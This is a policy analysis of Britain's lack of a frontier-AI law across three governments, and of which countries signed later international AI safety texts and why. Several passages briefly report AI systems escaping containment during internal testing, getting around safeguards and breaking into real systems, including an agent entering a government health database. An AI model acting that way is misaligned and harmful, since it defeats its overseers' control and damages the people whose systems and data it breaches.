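American policy on frontier AI reversed twice after Bletchley, but British policy has changed little. Under three prime ministers from two parties, a public institute has tested the most capable models, but no statute has required developers to allow the tests. As the summit's host, Britain staked more of its reputation on the declaration than any other signatory, so if endorsing it made any government more likely to pass a frontier law, it should have done so in Britain.

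### Sunak's refusal to rush

On 26 October 2023, six days before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on the dangers of AI. He said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most extreme case people could lose control of it altogether. He announced a safety institute because he did not want companies "marking their own homework". But he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

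This fitted a policy his government had already published. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. That can work for a medical device or a credit-scoring tool, which already has a regulator, but no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models as such. The King's Speech, which lists the laws the government plans for the coming session, took place six days after the declaration and contained no AI bill.

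In February 2024, Sunak's ministers accepted that every country would have to legislate once it understood the risks better, and they discussed binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. This went further than anything they had said before the summit, so it could be a small commitment effect. But their main argument was that existing regulators left gaps, and they set no date for legislation.

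### Labour's promise and its delays

The Labour Party went into the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a large majority and made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The wording was softer this time, as the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Its list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

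In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. He planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute more independent of ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill, which Labour had expected to publish by Christmas, would not appear before the summer. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. The original short bill would have required companies to hand over large language models for the institute to test. Ministers now wanted a broader bill that would also settle a dispute over training AI on copyrighted work.

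A new session of Parliament began in 2026, but the bill still did not appear. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity across many sectors but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Labour had made voters a far more specific promise than the Bletchley Declaration, and voters can punish a government in a way that other signatories cannot. Labour had the votes in Parliament to keep that promise, but almost two and a half years later it has not introduced a bill.

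### The Burnham government: stronger warnings, same law

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, describes catastrophic risk in stronger terms than the declaration did. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and called this a "dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also created a cabinet AI committee, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

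Burnham wants other governments to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their risk management. At home he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. His announcement does not mention the Bletchley Declaration.

At Labour's autumn conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued against a frontier bill. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training, and a developer who buys licences avoids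 that risk. Copyright law also does not address whether a model is dangerous. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would leave people there exposed to models trained in California.

Narayan (2026) made a better argument in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. In Narayan's account, Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate to enforce them. Narayan concluded that Britain needs institutions with expertise as well as laws. This is a good reason to build the AI Security Institute, as the safety institute is now called. But the Factory Act of 1833 gave its four inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, and the institute's hundred or so specialists have no such right over AI companies.

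### The cyber bill as a partial substitute

In the same speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The closest thing to a frontier law now before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water. In a written statement that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said the government was considering how to use the bill against cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI, for instance by having someone identify and report near misses.

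The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as much broader. She writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered by the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model.

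Smith opposes the clause, so she has reason to stress its reach. If she is right, though, ministers could gain something close to step 3 of the follow-through scale without announcing a frontier law. A generous coder might already move Britain from "absent" to "proposed". "Absent" still seems better, because the power would depend on who uses a model rather than on how dangerous it is, and it would impose no duties until ministers wrote the regulations.

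Ministers have left similar powers unused before. Rough reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but that they had made none by mid-October.

### What the Commons committee found missing

On 18 November 2026 eleven MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven of them from the governing party, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most thorough official criticism of this position. They call the institute's work invaluable but find that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

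The MPs point out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when it thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees. The last problem is the most serious for catastrophic risk, because even perfect access would not solve it.

The committee lists ten gaps. The table compares the four most relevant to the Bletchley and Seoul texts with the rules in places that have legislated.

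| Gap | Position in Britain | Rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers choose whether to give the institute access | The EU's AI Office can demand it |
| Incident reporting | The cyber bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours | The EU and California require frontier developers to report |
| Power to stop a model | No power designed for this | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
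| Risk thresholds | No official definition of acceptable risk | The EU presumes systemic risk above a set amount of training computation |

The committee also wants controls on what companies do with models before release, including enforceable containment. A British law with such controls would cover escapes during internal testing, which the EU's Act may not cover. One such escape led to the Hugging Face break-in.

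The MPs think one statute would not be enough, so they recommend targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The main difficulty, which they concede, is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

Other parliamentarians had been pressing ministers since the summer's incidents. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which examines gaps in existing law before and after companies deploy AI. The report focuses mainly on discrimination, privacy and access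 to a remedy, so it deals mostly with regulating uses of AI.

Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, which gives ministers until mid-January 2027. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds has already responded to one of the committee's main points. On 6 December he told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a frontier law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, although it was the central duty in the bill Labour had planned two years earlier. Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

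### Pressure from Washington

The Guardian's sources said in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. The timing fits their account. Kyle promised a law in the week of Trump's election, and the bill was delayed by the time Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris statement.

However, alignment with Washington does not explain British policy throughout the period. Biden imposed reporting duties on frontier developers two days before the summit, but Sunak did not copy them. Trump's government began restricting models in June 2026, and Britain did not follow that either.

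Dependence on American models explains more. British officials need the consent of American companies, and sometimes of the White House, to see a new model early. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose this access because of a new regulator. This fear discourages legislation whether the US administration is relaxed about AI or alarmed by it.

### A growth agenda older than Trump's return

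Sunak's 2023 white paper already called its approach "pro-innovation". According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a Lords committee said in February 2024 that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, the opposite of the MPs' criticism in 2026. The committee warned that Britain risked depending on foreign technology firms unless it paid more attention to AI's opportunities. Labour then made AI central to its plans for growth. In January 2025 it accepted all 50 recommendations of an action plan by Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. The peer who spoke in June 2026 also cited growth, saying that "the UK fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning.

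Concern about growth explains why ministers hesitated before Trump returned to office, but it is less clear why it should block a narrow law. Labour's manifesto had promised rules for only a "handful" of companies, nearly all of them American, so most British businesses would not have had to comply. The growth argument therefore depends on whether those companies would respond by investing less in Britain or releasing their models there later.

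In evidence published by UK Parliament, a minister also told a committee that "static forms of regulation" might not be well adapted to where AI was going. But in a Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP who favoured regulation recalled that Britain had tried to encourage innovation by holding back from regulating the internet, and had ended up with a few large companies in control.

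### Lack of parliamentary time

A lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation for the absence of a frontier AI law. Since 2024 the government has passed a long data bill and the Crime and Policing Act, and it has introduced the cyber bill. A short bill on testing would have needed far less time than any of these.

The copyright dispute made an AI bill more awkward. During 2025 the Lords repeatedly amended the data bill to protect writers and musicians, delaying its passage for weeks. Any bill about AI would have given them another chance to do so. But ministers chose to combine copyright with frontier safety, and they could have kept the two separate.

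### Whether voluntary access works better than a statute

The best argument for the present arrangement is that the institute sees models before they go on sale. A British law could most easily apply to models sold in Britain, so a company could avoid it by not selling there. Constantin reports that Reynolds argued rules would be no better than leaving companies unregulated if there were no companies to apply them to. The EU can take a greater risk of losing companies because its market is much larger.

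Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She takes this as a warning against regulation. But Britain's 7% can't be the result of a frontier law, because it had none. The AI Act could explain the EU's extra four percentage points, but so could the EU's rules on data protection and digital markets. Given these figures, Reynolds's fear of losing access looks somewhat exaggerated, at least for ordinary releases. However, they are little help in predicting how companies would treat a medium-sized country that demanded to inspect their most sensitive models.

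In September 2026 the voluntary system came under strain:

- On 9 September Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.
- By 25 September there were reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new models, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House had asked to review them first.
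- On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that, after talks with the companies and the American government, Britain had retained its access. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The arrangement would again include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

Ministers can reasonably say that diplomacy fixed the problem within weeks, and that a legal demand might have forced the companies to choose between British law and the White House. The committee can reply that the institute lost access just as the models were becoming more dangerous, and could lose it again whenever an American official objects. Both seem partly right. A law could have given the companies a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, though it could not have overruled the US government.

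The choice is also less stark than Reynolds suggests. Kyle's plan in 2024 was to put the existing agreements into law, which would have changed little for companies that were already cooperating. And access is only one of the ten gaps the committee identified. Requiring developers to report serious incidents would not weaken the institute, and several developers already have to report them in California and the EU.

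### Broken promise or consistent policy

Britain has met its commitments under the Bletchley Declaration. These covered public testing capability and research, and Britain has built one of the strongest testing bodies in the world. They did not include a frontier law, and Sunak had ruled out an early one before the declaration was signed. The unmet commitment is Labour's promise to voters, which the party has until the next general election, due by August 2029, to keep. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports a decision to put international agreement before dedicated domestic law. That decision and Reynolds's interview make a frontier bill unlikely soon.

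A forecaster who assumed that the policy in Sunak's October 2023 speech would not change would have been right about its main features for three years. The signature could have led a forecaster to expect the institute, which Sunak had already announced, but it gave no basis for predicting whether a law would follow. A forecast based on Labour's manifesto would have been wrong so far, even though the manifesto made a clear promise and the party went on to win.

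Britain's dependence on foreign AI developers, and its hope of attracting their investment, explain the lack of a frontier AI law better than insincerity does. Successive governments have spent hundreds of millions of pounds on AI safety and security, and an unconcerned government would probably have spent some of that money elsewhere. A government can believe that frontier AI might be catastrophic and still decide that legislating alone would lose it more influence over the technology than it gained.

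## Whether early signatories backed stronger international texts later

A government may decline to regulate frontier AI at home because it doubts that one country's rules would achieve much, yet still welcome an agreement that bound every country. Domestic policy is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a government would join a treaty. No treaty that limits frontier AI and provides for verification exists yet, so the closest test is how governments responded to the international texts that followed Bletchley and Seoul.

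The table covers the four most relevant texts. None is legally binding.

| Text | Most demanding request | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Cooperation on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trusted AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
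| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Explore an international institution that can enable verification | Absent at launch | Absent at launch | Absent at launch |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, November 2026 | A common framework for evaluating frontier models | Absent | Absent | Signed |

### Paris and New Delhi: broad texts

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement. According to RUSI, The Times reported that the United States had insisted the text leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign, as did Britain and several other governments that had taken part in the Bletchley process.

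The Paris signatures were a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk. China signed and Britain did not, but at Seoul nine months earlier, China, not Britain, had withheld its signature from the ministers' statement on severe risks. Britain objected that the Paris text did too little on national security, and 21 months later it signed a narrower text on weapons and loss of control.

More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, China and Britain, so signing it hardly distinguished one government from another. India took a more specific step at the same summit by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI (Open, *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*).

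### Rival groups in the summer of 2026

Pax Silica held its second summit in Washington in June 2026. Thirty-five governments signed a statement there, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and does not mention catastrophic risk. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026).

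Governments had reasons to sign that had little to do with their views on regulation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among officials and experts in July 2026. Participants thought many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5.

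China was building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil. Seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

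This was formally the firmest commitment of the period because it creates an intergovernmental organisation, but it is poor evidence of treaty willingness as defined here. China presents WAICO as a way to help developing countries build and use AI, and some participants in the July discussion called it more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. A government can join a body that provides training and technology without being ready to accept limits.

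Kazakhstan belonged to Pax Silica by June, signed the WAICO agreement in July and endorsed the call for control of frontier models in September. Each was probably a sensible way to stay on good terms with the other governments involved, but together they are almost no evidence of whether Kazakhstan would let inspectors into a data centre.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its most useful evidence came from the more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking is more informative than a declaration that welcomes everything, because governments had to place some priorities below others. It suggests that most governments worry more about missing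 out on AI than about losing control of it.

The United States sent a senior adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. Although the EU has the strictest frontier law of any signatory, it did not request binding international limits in its statement, published in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It supported independent scientific evidence, information-sharing and further dialogue. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

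### What leaders asked for in September

The strongest text came from outside the summit series. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal with other leaders, who referred to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and broken into real systems. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

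1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to get scientific expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

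The third request goes well beyond Bletchley and Seoul because it includes verification, one of the two parts of treaty willingness, but it lacks the other, binding limits. The leaders asked states only to "explore" the institution, so a government could comply just by discussing the idea. The thresholds don't exist yet either, because the Seoul ministers never published the ones they had planned.

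The word "mandatory" is also weaker than it seems, because it appears in a request to companies and the leaders did not commit to passing laws that would compel anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reasonably describes the leaders as calling for mandatory testing, but a signatory with no frontier AI law can leave its own rules as they are.

### How well Bletchley predicted the September signatures

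Stanciuc counted 21 countries. The published list has 20, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 20. The European Commission signed too.

Ten of the 20 had signed at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other ten were Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and South Africa. The second half of the table repeats the comparison within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had 38 members at the time of the Bletchley summit.

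| Countries | Signed the September call at launch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley signatories | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| Other UN members | 10 of 165 | 6% |
| OECD members that signed at Bletchley | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| OECD members that did not | 6 of 22 | 27% |

Among OECD countries, those that signed at Bletchley were 1.6 times as likely as the others to sign in September. If signing at Bletchley made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in four. Among all countries the ratio is six, but the 165 countries that did not sign at Bletchley include many small and poor states that neither Britain in 2023 nor Norway and Finland in 2026 had much reason to approach.

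Of the 38 OECD members, 13 (34%) signed in September, compared with 44% of the members that had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The difference is modest, and some of it probably reflects whatever led Britain to invite those countries to Bletchley.

Geography also helped determine who signed. Four of the five Nordic countries signed in September, as did Estonia and Latvia, and none of these six had been at Bletchley. Støre and Stubb presumably started with the leaders they knew best, much as Britain had chosen its own guests for Bletchley.

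Signing the more specific Seoul Ministerial Statement was no better a predictor. The UK government lists 27 countries as signatories, and nine of them (33%) signed the September call.

For a treaty, the missing countries matter more than any of these percentages. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent at launch. None of the 20 signatories is home to a leading developer, and eight are EU members, whose companies already have duties under the AI Act. Most signatories were therefore asking for oversight of other countries' companies. A government can make that request sincerely, but it is weak evidence of what that government would accept if its own companies had the most to lose. The United Arab Emirates, which has built its own models, is a partial exception.

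An absence is also weaker evidence than a refusal, because the list stayed open and it is unclear which governments the organisers approached before the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline, but France has since joined, along with others. Adding France brings the Bletchley share to 11 of 28, or 39%. Each new signatory from outside the Bletchley group raises the non-Bletchley share by only 0.6 points, so even ten of them would take it no higher than 12%. The raw ratio of the Bletchley share to the non-Bletchley share would then be a little over three. Later signatures are also harder to interpret, because a government takes less political risk by joining a list of 20 names than by starting one.

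Events in 2026 explain the call better than what governments signed in 2023. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the call two days before he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's UN General Debate, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

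### The November declaration

Nine states and nine companies signed another text in Paris on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

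Five of the nine states had signed at Bletchley. That is 18% of the Bletchley countries, compared with 2% of the others (four of 165). The ratio is again large, but moving one signature between the groups would change it a great deal. France also chose which states to invite, which may have affected the ratio.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, and agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Policy makers promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The companies' firmest promise was to have ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use".

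The November text is weaker than the September one on international oversight. It proposes no new institution and leaves standards to "competent national authorities". On incidents, the signatories would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) said the text lacks teeth, and these qualifications partly support that criticism.

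The softer wording may explain who signed. Britain and Japan had not joined the September call at its launch but accepted the November text, which leaves authority with national governments. This is consistent with governments preferring to cooperate without an international supervisor, though nine signatures are not enough to establish that.

Dozens of countries signed a second declaration in Paris that week, on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The United Arab Emirates signed it and had signed the September call, but is not among the nine states that signed the frontier text. The child-protection declaration attracted several times as many signatures as the frontier text, which is unsurprising because it was less controversial and hardly any government loses by promising to protect children.

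### Washington: control at home, no global governance

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September, with France in the chair. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three months before the meeting, and President Trump signed an accord with six companies on controlling frontier models six days after it.

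These positions are compatible. When The National asked about the Anthropic order, the State Department replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The administration wants to control dangerous models itself. Tighter domestic policy is therefore weak evidence that Washington would accept a treaty. It could even suggest the opposite, since a government that treats frontier models as strategic assets has more reason to keep foreign inspectors away from them.

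However, the Center on International Cooperation also lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that autumn's developments. A government that rejects global governance may still accept a limited arrangement with its main rival when both would benefit. Neither country had signed the September call, so the list of signatories gave no reason to expect the deal. The deal is probably better evidence about the prospects for a treaty than all the declarations of 2026, because both governments with leading developers took part in it.

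### Beijing: support for the UN, no signature

China supports a role for the UN in governing AI, and its ambassador took the opposite position from Kratsios at the Security Council. But China did not sign the September call, whose leaders wanted UN members to explore such a role.

China's reasons are unclear. The call was a European initiative, and China had just founded its own organisation in Shanghai. The call also mentions verification, which could one day mean foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories. So far the UN's work on AI has consisted of discussion and scientific reports, and supporting it requires little of China. That support also earns goodwill from developing countries, which China courts with cheap models that anyone can download.

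Experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about the reasons for China's position, and its signatures are consistent with both of their views. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Others thought recent American models, and the US government's reaction to them, might already have begun to change Chinese policymakers' minds.

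### London: a global agreement without a domestic law

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Britain has no frontier AI law, and his government shows little interest in passing one soon.

Britain can defend this combination, since an agreement that covered American and Chinese companies would achieve much more than a domestic law. But Britain would be more persuasive in asking other countries to accept binding duties if it had already imposed some on AI companies itself. It has not yet done so, and American or Chinese negotiators could fairly ask why they should agree to rules that Britain has avoided making at home.

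Britain's recent agreements suggest caution. On 12 November it agreed with Norway, which had co-written the September call, to cooperate on testing and promote more compatible international rules for advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

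### What would cost more than a declaration

An action is useful evidence that a government would accept a treaty if a government opposed to one would find the action too burdensome. Possible examples are providing money, giving inspectors access, drafting treaty text and passing domestic laws that depend on what other countries do.

Money is the easiest form of support to observe. The September call mentions no sum, so a signatory could stand out by offering to fund an international evaluation centre for ten years. The United States has put money into Pax Silica, and in July it invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. That spending shows Washington takes supply chains seriously. Funding for AI oversight would be harder to interpret, because a government might pay mainly to host the institution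 or to influence what it measures.

Access is harder to fake. A country could invite foreign evaluators to test its companies' unreleased models, or let them check how much computation a data centre is using. President Lyndon Johnson made a similar offer in December 1967, when he proposed opening American civilian nuclear facilities to international inspectors so that states without nuclear weapons would not be the only ones inspected under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty. The offer excluded anything of direct national security significance, which limited what the United States gave up. A similar exclusion for AI might cover the most important models, because governments now regard them as security assets.

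Drafting a text costs little, but it forces governments to take positions. Officials can all endorse "verification" and mean different things by it. Once someone proposes that inspectors may enter a site within 48 hours, each government has to accept the clause, object or propose a different deadline. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, diplomats have worked this way, going through a "rolling text" that they keep updating, according to SIPRI. But the mandate of those talks for 2024 to 2026 is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it would be binding. States that don't want a treaty can take part in drafting for years, particularly when decisions require consensus.

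Finally, a parliament could pass a law that takes effect only when other countries pass similar ones. For instance, it might ban training AI above a certain capability level once the United States and China both enact verified limits. This would address the common objection that restraint by one country only helps its rivals.

Passing a law that imposes limits only if America and China do too reveals more about a government's willingness when it expects them to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwilling government counts the limits as a loss of 100 units and the praise for passing the law as a gain of 6. If it puts the chance of American and Chinese limits at 5%, its expected loss is 5, and it will pass the law for the praise. At 50%, the expected loss is 50, and only a willing government would pass it. The EU made a similar conditional offer in climate policy, promising to cut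 emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. The EU never judged that they had, and the target stayed at 20%.

Some of the proposals that company leaders and scientists made at the Security Council would help to separate willing governments from unwilling ones. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that let states verify each other's commitments. Support for the ban would reveal little, because almost every state already belongs to a treaty that outlaws biological weapons. But that treaty has no inspection system, so a government that agreed to verification would be accepting something new.

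*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further and called for licensing of frontier AI. The session was a briefing, so governments could listen to both men without committing to anything.

### Whether weak statements lead to stronger ones

The strongest argument for the declarations is that later ones can build on earlier ones. Velasco and colleagues argue that regular meetings kept governments and companies under pressure to deliver, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models drew on earlier summit commitments. The November signatories cite the September call and the promises companies made in Seoul. Over three years, the most ambitious language moved from understanding risks together to an institution that could enable verification, and leaders who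 had not been at Bletchley wrote that later language.

Statements may also matter more in an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. If so, officials who have already agreed on what counts as an incident could negotiate faster then. The ozone talks followed roughly this course, as countries adopted a vague convention before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

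The case against is that the texts have not become steadily stronger. The New Delhi declaration was less demanding than the Seoul statement. Norway and Finland called on states to explore an international institution, and Bahrain, Canada and the Netherlands joined the call. Seven weeks later, in November, all five signed a text that did not include one. Signing another declaration also lets a leader claim to be acting, which may reduce the pressure to do anything harder. Hathaway suspected that human rights treaties have the same effect.

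In February 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh, a defender of the early summits, wrote in the RUSI commentary that a major security incident might raise governments' concern about AI, and that a narrow focus on advanced models would make American support easier to win. This forecast has had a mixed record. The incidents of 2026 did raise concern, but the United States signed neither the September text nor the November one, although both had that narrow focus. The incident deal with China fits the prediction better, though it came from bilateral talks rather than a declaration.

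The statements probably do some good as preparation, as long as nobody counts them as progress towards a treaty. They may get officials used to words such as "verification" and "threshold" and show which governments are willing to go first. But the supporters' argument depends on a next step in which governments give something up, and after three years the two countries that matter most have made only one agreement on frontier AI risk, a narrow one. The September signatories will have an early chance to go further at the second UN dialogue in May 2027, where any of them could submit a draft plan for the institution they asked others to explore.
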